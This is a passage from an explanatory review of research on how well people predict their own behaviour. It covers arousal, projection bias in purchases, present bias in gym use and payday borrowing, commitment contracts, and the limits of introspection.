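*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) is the best-known study of the empathy gap and may also be the easiest to overinterpret. In it, 35 male Berkeley students answered questions on a laptop at home about which sexual activities appealed to them, whether they would use a condom, and whether they would mislead or pressure a woman to get sex. They answered on a scale from 0 ("no") through 50 ("possibly") to 100 ("yes"). The main analysis covered the 24 men who answered once in a normal state and once while masturbating to erotic pictures, at least a day apart.

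The men's average answer to whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history was 88 when they were calm and 69 when they were aroused. Their average answer to whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no rose from 20 when calm to 45 when aroused. Their beliefs about the facts hardly changed. Their average answer to whether a woman could get pregnant if the man withdrew before ejaculating was 92 in both states.

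Ariely and Loewenstein infer that men have little insight into how arousal affects them, because calm men who knew its effects could have allowed for them in their answers. Twelve of the men answered a third time, when they were calm again, and their answers were no closer to their aroused answers than their first calm answers had been. They didn't seem to have learned anything from answering while aroused, although a modest change could easily go undetected in a group of 12.

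But nobody observed what the men did. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers were more accurate, but acknowledge that they can't tell. A calm man might have thought a question about condoms was asking how he generally behaves, not how he would behave at the height of arousal. Or arousal may have made the men more willing to admit things. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that answers to the embarrassing questions should then have changed the most, but the changes were fairly similar across questions. This suggests that embarrassment doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show that the aroused men would have behaved as they said.

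Later studies support an effect of arousal on intentions. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis, repeated the test with 91 men and women, using video clips and imagined romantic situations. It also put some participants in an angry, amused or neutral state for comparison. Arousal affected their sexual decisions, but less than in the 2006 study. Crosby et al. (2021) cite two other studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms, and one in which both men and women played blackjack more riskily when aroused. So the effect doesn't seem to be limited to men. But these findings don't establish that people fail to foresee the effect, because someone could know that arousal makes them reckless. The studies of smokers are better evidence of a forecasting error.

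### Coats, convertibles and habits

Projection bias matters most for purchases that last. How much someone would enjoy a tent varies from day to day, and a buyer should care about the average over all the days she will own it. But a biased buyer gives too much weight to how she feels in the shop. Suppose a good lasts D days, is worth m on an average day and m₁ on the day of purchase, and costs P. Then

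true expected gain = D · m − P

gain the buyer expects = D · m + α · D · (m₁ − m) − P

Suppose a tent costs 230, will last 100 days and is worth 2 on an average day. Buying it is a mistake, because its total value is only 200. But on a sunny spring morning, the tent seems worth 3 a day. With an α of 0.4, the buyer expects a total value of 200 + 0.4 × 100 × 1 = 240 and buys it. On a wet day, when the tent seems worth only 1 a day, she would expect 160.

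If she had only one chance to buy the tent, she would be as likely to buy it by mistake as to pass it up by mistake. But most people can return to a shop, and buying is usually easier than undoing a purchase. She can decide against the tent on 20 dull days and then buy it on one sunny day. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people, on average, to buy too many durable goods.

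Real purchases fit the formula's prediction. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items such as winter clothing and found that the colder it was on the day people ordered an item, the more likely they were to return it. Busse and colleagues (2015) found that the weather at the time of purchase affected whether American car buyers chose convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles, even though cars are expensive and people keep them through many changes of weather.

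Some purchases also change the buyer's later tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to stop when she graduates. She knows that cigarettes are addictive but underestimates how much she will want them by then, so she keeps smoking. Higher spending can have a similar effect, because people get used to a better standard of living and then need to spend more to enjoy it as much. If they underestimate this, they spend too much early in life and, once used to it, may spend even more than they had planned.

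This could explain why many households save less than they intend, but so could naivety about self-control. The formula also suggests that people will keep putting off retirement as their expensive tastes grow. But Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well, although they think standard retirement ages may partly explain this accuracy.

### Impulse, learning or attention?

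Some of this evidence might also be explained by impulsiveness, with people choosing whatever satisfies them soonest. That could be why employees swapped their fruit for chocolate at the last minute. But impulsiveness doesn't explain advance choices well, because a snack in a week doesn't relieve hunger now, and an extra dose in five days doesn't relieve a craving today.

What people learn from their present state probably doesn't fully explain these results. Feeling hungry at five in the afternoon can remind someone that she will probably be hungry at five next week. But the hungry employees also chose more unhealthy snacks for just after lunch, when that reminder was no use to them. The participants on buprenorphine knew their schedule, so a craving gave them little new information about the future.

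Learning is a more plausible explanation for purchases. A freezing day can teach someone that her old coat is too thin, and a sunny test drive can show her how pleasant a convertible is. Busse and colleagues considered several explanations in which car buyers behaved rationally, and concluded that none fully accounted for the effect of the weather. Learning also has trouble explaining the returned catalogue orders, because a woman who had learned that she needed a warmer coat would have no special reason to send it back. But cold days may also attract casual shoppers who return more of everything they buy, so the returns alone don't prove projection bias.

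The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. On a sunny day, a car buyer may notice the folding roof and forget about the luggage space, even if she judges her future tastes correctly. Salience may also have contributed to the results on sexual arousal, since the men saw erotic pictures only in the aroused sessions.

Salience is a less convincing alternative explanation for the snack experiment. The researchers showed everyone the same snacks, so if crisps and chocolate stood out more to some employees than to others, it was probably because those employees were hungrier. Salience would then be part of how hunger distorts a forecast. The two explanations do suggest different remedies. If a hungry shopper is only overlooking something, reminding her of the dinner she has planned should help. If she knows about the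 dinner but can't imagine being full, she will do better to shop after eating.

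## Do people foresee their own lapses of self-control?

Present bias probably explains why so many of the Amsterdam employees swapped their fruit for an unhealthy snack at the last minute. But the swaps don't show whether the employees expected to change their minds. Someone who knows she will give in to chocolate can keep it out of the house, while someone who doesn't know will keep making plans and breaking them.

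### Present bias and naivety

Economists usually describe present bias with a single number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. When a person decides, she counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies everything later by β:

value of an option = what happens today + β × (everything that happens later)

(The full model also discounts each further day slightly, which makes little difference over a week.) Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias. Because tomorrow and next month get the same β, the bias doesn't affect a choice between two later dates until the earlier one arrives.

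Suppose a gym visit takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of health benefit later, and a woman has a β of 0.5. On Sunday, she wants to go on Wednesday. Both the effort and the benefit are still in the future, so she halves both, and the benefit (5) outweighs the effort (3). On Wednesday, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still halved, so the effort (6) outweighs the benefit (5) and she stays at home.

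Her prediction on Sunday depends on what she believes her β will be on Wednesday. Economists write this belief as β̂ (beta-hat). If her β̂ is 0.8, she expects the benefit to feel like 8 on Wednesday, which is more than 6, so she predicts that she will go. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call a person naive if she believes she will have no present bias, and sophisticated if she knows her true β. A partly naive person knows she has some present bias but underestimates it.

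| Person (true β = 0.5) | β̂ | Benefit she expects to feel on the day | Predicts | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 10 | Going | Stays at home |
| Partly naive | 0.8 | 8 | Going | Stays at home |
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 5 | Staying at home | Stays at home |

A partly naive person often predicts her own behavior correctly. If the visit cost 4, she would predict going and go, and if it cost 9, she would predict staying at home and stay. She is wrong only when the cost is between 5 and 8. In general, for a visit worth b, she is wrong only when the cost is between βb and β̂b. So people can be badly wrong about their β and still predict most of what they do, as long as few of their decisions fall in that range.

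### Gym visits

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, paying more than $17 a visit. 80% of them would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes, which were available at $10 a visit. The average loss over a whole membership was about $600, out of roughly $1,400 spent.

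Overpaying doesn't prove that these members were naive, because a member who foresaw her own lapses might choose a flat fee on purpose. Once she has paid it, each visit is free, so she is more likely to go. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore asked 48 people in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to visit their health club in the next month. They expected 9.50 visits on average, while members of the New England clubs actually averaged 4.17. The two groups lived on opposite sides of the country, and nobody recorded how often the 48 went. But attendance in New England was low in almost every group, whether divided by age, sex or club, so the Californians probably didn't go twice as often.

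In another experiment, described in Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, 836 new gym members predicted that they would visit three times a week on average. They went twice in the first week and about once a week after eight weeks.

Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Naivety can explain this delay. Suppose cancelling takes effort worth $10, and each day's delay wastes $2.33 of a $70 monthly fee. To a member with a β of 0.5, cancelling today costs $10, while cancelling tomorrow seems to cost half of $12.33, or about $6.20, so she puts it off. If she is fully naive, she is sure she will cancel tomorrow, because she expects to weigh the full amounts then, and $10 is less than $12.33. But the next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again.

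DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that someone without present bias who had stopped going to the gym would take at most about four days, on average, to cancel. Some members may have forgotten to cancel, since the contract renewed automatically, but that doesn't explain why people expected to make 9.50 visits a month.

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited students and staff at Berkeley who didn't exercise regularly. Participants predicted how often they would go to the campus gym in each of five later weeks. They made these predictions twice, before and after a month in which half of them could earn $100 for going twice a week. For weeks without payment, the half who weren't offered the $100 predicted an average of 1.45 visits a week the first time and 1.06 the second time, but they actually made 0.26.

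Participants were better at predicting how they would respond to money. In some weeks, they had a coupon that paid between $1 and $7 for each day they went to the gym. They expected to go about 2.0 more times a week with a $7 coupon than with a $1 coupon, and they actually went about 1.9 more times. But they expected the $1 coupon to add 1.7 visits compared with no coupon, and it added only 0.6.

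Acland and Levy also reported that the $100 month had created an exercise habit, which participants had failed to foresee. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, found that this result depended on misreported estimates. The correct estimates don't confirm a habit, so they don't show that participants failed to foresee one. His correction doesn't concern the finding that participants overestimated how often they would go to the gym.

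### Work, phones and loans

A forecast of gym visits can be wrong for reasons other than self-control, such as an unexpectedly busy month. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measured present bias more directly, using dull transcription work. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any later date, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of about 0.83.

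In one version of their abstract, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, that would put β̂ at about 0.97 or 0.98. So someone who agreed to do 100 tasks next week, but would do only 89 if she had to start now, would have predicted that she'd do 98 or 99. Participants were almost completely naive about their present bias, but their predictions were only about a tenth too high because the bias was mild.

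Experiments may underestimate present bias because researchers often carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random. Reddinger (2025) had workers choose how to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days in advance and again just before the work began. Their present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect.

People seem to only partly foresee their lapses of self-control with phones, even though they can see how often they use them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants received temporary payments for using social media less, and some could set limits on their future screen time. The limits reduced use substantially, which suggests that people wanted help with a problem they knew they had. But participants were also partly unaware of their self-control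 problems, and paid too little attention to how using their phones now would increase their use later.

An earlier estimate was that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), still puts the share at about a third. These figures measure lapses, not forecasting errors. A man who expects to scroll until midnight and does so has a self-control problem, but he has predicted it correctly.

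Payday borrowers, apart from the least experienced, seem to foresee fairly well whether they will borrow again. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due when the borrower next gets paid. Critics often argue that people take one out because they wrongly expect to repay it quickly and not need another. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a large lender. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* gives the sample as 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three quarters predicted correctly on average, which 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics had not expected.

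The result is evidence against the idea that repeat borrowing takes most borrowers by surprise, though some experienced borrowers may still have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans would leave borrowers worse off than existing regulation does, while limits on repeat borrowing might help them repay faster.

### Does wanting a commitment show self-knowledge?

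A commitment device is an arrangement that restricts a person's later choices or penalizes some of them. For example, a man might hand a friend $50 and get it back only if he goes to the gym. A naive person sees no need for such a device, because he expects to go anyway. Economists have therefore often taken demand for these devices as a sign that people foresee their lapses.

Researchers can also test whether people foresee their lapses by measuring how much they will pay for a reward. Suppose a coupon pays $5 for each gym visit and a woman expects to make four visits with it, earning $20. If she has no self-control problem, the coupon is worth at most $20 to her, since she would otherwise have preferred to skip some of those visits. If she would pay $25, she must value being pushed to go.

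The payday borrowers were willing to pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid borrowing again, and Allcott and colleagues infer from this that the borrowers saw themselves as inconsistent over time. The Berkeley participants placed no such premium on their incentive, a coupon that paid $5 per visit. They predicted that with it they would make about 4.7 visits a week, earning roughly $23, but they valued it at about $21. They seem to have seen the extra visits as a burden rather than as help with a weakness.

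Demand for penalties is harder to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that could penalise them but never pay them extra. Many of the 1,248 participants took contracts for going more often, and these contracts increased exercise. But the people who took them were hardly any more likely to have a self-control problem, or to believe they had one, than those who declined. Demand for the contracts also fell when participants were given information that made them more aware of their inconsistency.

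Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts for going to the gym less, which hardly anyone should need to overcome laziness. Someone who accepts both kinds of contract may have misunderstood the offer, or may just be inclined to say yes. Comparing the two kinds helps researchers estimate how much of the demand for contracts comes from such confusion.

Some of the demand may come from partial naivety, which can make the contract harmful. Suppose a visit costs 9 and brings 10 later, and a woman with a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.8 can sign a contract that fines her 2 for staying at home. Without the contract, she expects the benefit to feel like 8 on the day, so she predicts that she won't go. With it, she expects going to be worth 8 − 9 = −1, which is better than paying the fine of 2, so she expects to go and signs. On the day, going is worth only 5 − 9 = −4, so she stays at home and pays the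 fine.

A sophisticated woman with the same β would refuse this contract because she would know that only a fine above 4 could get her to the gym. A naive woman would think it unnecessary. Only the partly naive woman signs, and she would have been better off without the offer. This could explain why greater awareness can reduce demand for contracts, and it fits Carrera and colleagues' estimate that their contracts left people worse off on balance. They also estimate that paying people for each visit would have achieved the same change in behaviour more efficiently.

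Commitment contracts can work when people set modest targets. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) describes a study in which workers met their targets 97% of the time, far more often than in any other study of such contracts. The workers seem to have used the contracts to stop themselves going home early rather than to achieve more than usual. But the post warns that these contracts may hurt more people than they help when people misjudge their future selves.

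### Intentions and actions

Psychologists have separately studied broken plans as a gap between intention and behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour changed by only 0.36. In a review, Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimated that people act on their intentions about half the time.

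Both figures need careful interpretation. Whatever strengthened people's intentions may also have changed their behaviour in other ways, for instance by teaching them a skill, in which case the intentions had less effect than 0.36 suggests. But some people may have reported stronger intentions just to please the researchers, which would make real intentions look less effective than they are.

People can also intend to do something they don't expect to do. A smoker can sincerely intend to stop and think he will probably fail, so a broken intention doesn't necessarily show that he failed to foresee the lapse. This raises a doubt about the gym studies, because people asked for a prediction may have described their intentions instead. The coupon results at Berkeley make that somewhat less likely. With a $1 coupon, participants said they would go about 3.3 times a week, and the amount of money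 they would accept in place of the coupon implied about 3.4 visits. They had a reason to choose carefully, since the researchers paid out on one randomly chosen decision. If they had only been stating a hope, they should have accepted less money for the coupon.

### Why the woman didn't go to the gym

When someone predicts that she will go to the gym on Wednesday and then doesn't, present bias is only one possible reason. When she made the prediction, she may have underestimated how strongly she would want to stay on the sofa. Her circumstances may have changed, for example if she sprained her ankle on Tuesday. Or she may have decided after a few visits that the gym does her less good than she had thought.

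One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask her on Wednesday evening about her plans for the following week. If she still plans to go next Wednesday, she probably hasn't changed her mind. If she plans to start again when her ankle heals, the injury is a good explanation. If nothing like an injury has happened and she makes and breaks the same plan every week, she is probably wrong about herself.

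Changed circumstances don't excuse a forecast that is too high week after week. Nobody can foresee a particular sprained ankle or late meeting, but a careful forecaster expects something to get in the way in many weeks and lowers her prediction accordingly. Participants at Berkeley seem not to have allowed enough for such obstacles at the start of term. Their predictions fell by about 0.7 visits a week between the first meeting and the second, a month later. The fall was just as large when Acland and Levy compared only forecasts made five weeks ahead, so it didn't happen merely because the predicted weeks were closer. They suggest that participants had first overestimated their free time. But the second predictions were still two to four times too high, so free time probably wasn't the whole problem.

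The transcription experiment gives better evidence of present bias itself. Participants kept choosing more tasks for later dates than for the present. If they had changed their minds about the work, they should have wanted less of it on later dates too. A run of busy days could explain why someone did less than she had planned, but it is unlikely to explain a gap in chosen tasks between the present and every later date across seven weeks.

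### Does experience help?

In the payday study, only the least experienced borrowers were too optimistic, which suggests that people learn. Borrowers get clear feedback, because each loan has a due date and they either repay it without borrowing again or they don't. People who skip the gym get no such reminder, and the health club charges them the same fee whether or not they go. The people in the Californian mall already belonged to health clubs, yet they seem to have expected about twice as many visits as they would make.

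But the study compared different borrowers instead of following the same ones as they gained experience. People who are surprised by how long they stay in debt may stop using payday lenders. The remaining borrowers would then include more people who had always expected to borrow again, so they would look well calibrated even if nobody had learned anything. Predicting the next loan is also easier for someone who borrows almost every month than for someone whose borrowing depends on whether the car breaks down.

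Even when people learn how they behave, they may not act on it. At the New England clubs, annual contracts ended unless members renewed them, and many people who rarely went let them expire. Those who stayed for a second year averaged 5.98 visits a month, compared with 4.36 for all annual members in their first year. Monthly members had just as much opportunity to notice that they weren't going, but they had to cancel to stop paying. After a little over a year, they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled, although they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

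## Do people know what moves them?

When people predict what they will want or do, they usually rely on a self-model, which is their set of beliefs about their own traits, motives and likely behaviour. A woman may expect to turn down a dull but well-paid job because she thinks she works more for interest than for money. If her self-model is wrong, she may mispredict her choices even when she knows exactly what the options will be.

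### Explaining a choice of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In a study presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

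In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked them to name a detergent, they were more likely than other students to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share giving the expected word from 10% to 20%. But the students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. For some words, though, more students said this than the pairs could have influenced.

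People also reported influences that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it thought it would have.

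Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions by judging which causes are plausible, without examining what went on in their minds. A messy crib sounds likely to make the scene more upsetting, but a place on a table doesn't sound like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. If this is right, outsiders with the same general knowledge should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant and rate her. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file estimated these influences from a one-line description of each detail.

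| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much readers liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, where everyone knows that good academic results count. Their other reports had little or no relation to the actual effects but closely resembled the outsiders' guesses.

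These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one rests on only five details. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the low figures don't rule out a fair amount of self-knowledge. The correlations also compare averages. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others less, its average effect could be close to zero even if every reader described her own reaction correctly.

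Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, which makes the claim hard to disprove.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, arguing that the findings don't hold up after accounting for what participants think the researcher expects of them.

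### Asking the right question

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of verbal reports depends on how researchers collect them. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can report what she is attending to. If a researcher asks her afterwards why she did something, she may have to reconstruct an answer because she never noticed the reason or has forgotten it. Ericsson and Simon disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson less than this suggests, since Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own sensations, feelings and plans better than an observer does.

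Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out what a good test of awareness requires. Researchers should ask during the decision or soon after it, give people good memory cues, and make sure a wish to look sensible doesn't affect the answers. They should also ask about the information that drove the decision. Newell and Shanks argue, following Smith and Miller, that the question about the stockings' position failed this last requirement.

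Shoppers in that study looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. Position affected only the order in which she looked, and she judged quality at each step, so she is right to say she chose on quality.

This is a good defence of her explanation, but it wouldn't much help her predict her next choice. If she believes that the fourth pair is better made, she will expect to choose it again after someone rearranges the table. But if she follows the rule that Newell and Shanks describe, she will choose whichever pair she sees last. To predict that, she would have to know how she compares the pairs as well as which qualities she compares.

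Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers did. Professionals' knowledge of their own judgments seems to depend on how researchers ask about it. When 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a company, their answers correlated at only 0.34 with the weights implied by their decisions. But Harries and colleagues found more self-knowledge when they asked doctors to recognise their own weights. The doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights implied by their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed most familiar. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

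Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept their criticism of how researchers measure awareness but think they understate the evidence for such influences. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an important role for an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that no unconscious influences exist. Newell and Shanks's criticism weakens the case that people are ignorant of their motives, but it doesn't show that people know them.

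### Defending a choice one didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group's explanations didn't match an average effect. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't be true. (In a later paper, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.)

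The 120 participants thought the study was about facial attractiveness. An experimenter showed each of them 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and they pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then put both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, participants picked it up and explained their choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind the chosen photograph. He slid the copy across and covered the chosen photograph with his sleeve, so participants were looking at the face they had rejected while explaining why they preferred it.

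Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches as they happened. Even those with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. After the session, the researchers revealed the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something pick out the switched photographs, which raised the overall detection rate from 13% to at most 26%. Before revealing the trick, the researchers had described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have noticed the switch.

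Participants explained the switched choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. But others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when they were holding a picture of a solemn woman. So participants sometimes remembered a real reason for their choice even though they missed the switch.

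Some participants may have noticed switches without admitting it, but reluctance to speak up doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which the effect persisted when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure. In a computer version of the face experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet they detected only 37% of the switches.

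The experiment is good evidence that people can confidently give detailed reasons that played no part in their choice. It is much weaker evidence about preferences. The choice of face had no consequences, and someone can have a real but slight preference and forget it seconds later. Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can form detailed intentions, and they think most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them. Participants also never chose between the same faces again, so the experiment doesn't show whether their preferences were stable. The woman with the job offer would notice if she ended up in the wrong city, but she might sincerely give reasons for moving that had little to do with her decision.

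### Reporting what mattered in a choice

People can do much better when they compare options feature by feature. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants in the United States make 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. In the standard model of such choices,

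value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is how the home scores on one feature, and each w is how much weight the person gives that feature. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing on a single feature or counting all the relevant features equally. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full formula. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they had probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

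For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine inferred ones. The average correlation was 0.80 for homes, 0.86 in a second study of homes, and 0.57 in a study of real films. The averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 after excluding people who used only one feature, whose weights were easy to report. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

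The researchers also showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them to work out that participant's weights accurately. These observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. So participants probably weren't just inferring their weights from their choices or from common knowledge. They may still have known things about themselves that the observers didn't, such as how much they had hated living in a small flat, but this explanation is less likely because participants with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate.

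The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

But conditions in these studies were favourable. Participants had the features listed in front of them, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone viewing a real flat might not realise how much the estate agent's charm or the sunny weather affected her.

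In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found far less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 participants named the feature that their choices implied mattered most to them. Guessing among the nine features would produce about 11%. But each participant made only 27 choices. Simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that their own study needed many choices from each person, in their case 100, to measure that person's weights accurately. Farber's method may therefore have misidentified what mattered most to many participants.

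Nisbett and Wilson would also say that participants who could have stated their weights before making any choices were remembering a rule rather than observing their own minds. That distinction matters for theories of introspection but not for forecasting. If a person can say in advance that she will care most about traffic, she can use that knowledge in a forecast wherever it came from. Morris and colleagues asked only about choices people had already made, so their study doesn't show how often people have such knowledge in advance.

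### Predicting one's own good behaviour

People have reason to flatter themselves when they predict their own generosity. Before a campus charity sale, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a daffodil and how many other students would. About twice as many students predicted that they would buy one as later said they had. Their predictions about other students were much more accurate. Other experiments on generous behaviour showed the same pattern.

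Epley and Dunning attribute part of the difference to the evidence people use. People consider how others generally behave when predicting someone else's behavior, but are reluctant to do so when predicting their own, perhaps because they feel they know their own character and good intentions. A student might know that most people walk past charity stalls but not apply this to herself. She may still be right that she is more generous than her friends, since these findings are only about averages.

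Knowing how people generally behave helps only if that knowledge is correct. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. People who were told about these experiments predicted that more witnesses would make no difference to their own behaviour or anyone else's. Most people seem to know that others give less to charity than they could, but many don't know that a crowd discourages helping.

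Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, found that people also overestimated how strongly they would react to someone else's bad behaviour. Participants who weren't Black saw a white actor make a racist remark about a Black actor, whom they took to be another participant. Others only imagined the scene, and expected to be very upset and to avoid the white person when choosing a partner for a task. Those who saw it reported little distress and were much more willing to work with the white person than the others had predicted. Some may have been more upset than they admitted, but that wouldn't explain their choice of partner.

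The women who imagined a harassing job interview made a similar mistake in predicting they would confront the interviewer. In both cases, people may have focused on what they believed was right and overlooked how awkward it would be to make a scene. Wanting to think well of themselves could also have contributed. But people also overestimate how often they will go to the gym, so pride in moral character can't explain every such mistake.

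### What friends can see

If people flatter themselves, their friends might be better judges of what they are like. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and by strangers who had just met them. She checked all three against how people behaved or performed in a series of tests.

People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while friends were the best judges of traits such as intelligence and creativity. For traits such as talkativeness, all three kinds of rating were about equally accurate. Vazire argues that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, and worse on traits they very much want to have. For example, someone can feel anxious without her friends noticing, but she may care too much about being clever to judge her own intelligence fairly.

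People know their own anxiety well, yet they often overestimate how anxious a future event will make them. Both can be true because someone can know that she is more anxious than most people and still predict too much anxiety before every exam. Vazire's results are about how people compare with one another on traits, so they don't show who better understands a person's reasons for a particular choice.

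### Right predictions from wrong explanations

People are probably most accurate about their feelings, their general level of anxiety and the features they deliberately compare when choosing. They are less accurate about influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order in which they see the options, and about how well they will behave when behaving well is awkward or requires a sacrifice. They may also be poor judges of their own intelligence or creativity, though friends can help them judge these traits.

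People can be wrong about their motives and still predict their feelings correctly. Suppose the woman with the job offer believes she enjoys her present job because the work is interesting, when she enjoys it because of her colleagues. If nothing changes, she can correctly predict that she will look forward to Monday. She could make the same prediction just by remembering previous Mondays, without any explanation of why she enjoys the job.

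The mistake matters when the supposed cause and the real cause no longer occur together. If the new job offers the same work with different people, her explanation leads her to expect to enjoy it just as much, and she may be disappointed. She can't discover the mistake by looking back on her happy Mondays, because she had both the work and the colleagues on all of them. She would learn more from remembering a month when her colleagues were away, or when she worked with them on something dull.

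## Can people predict how they will change over the years?

Even an accurate self-model can go out of date. If the woman with the job offer stays in the new city for ten years, she may come to care less about interesting work and more about free evenings. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages underestimate such changes. The name refers to how people seem to think they have only recently become who they are and will now stay that way.

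### Predicted and remembered change

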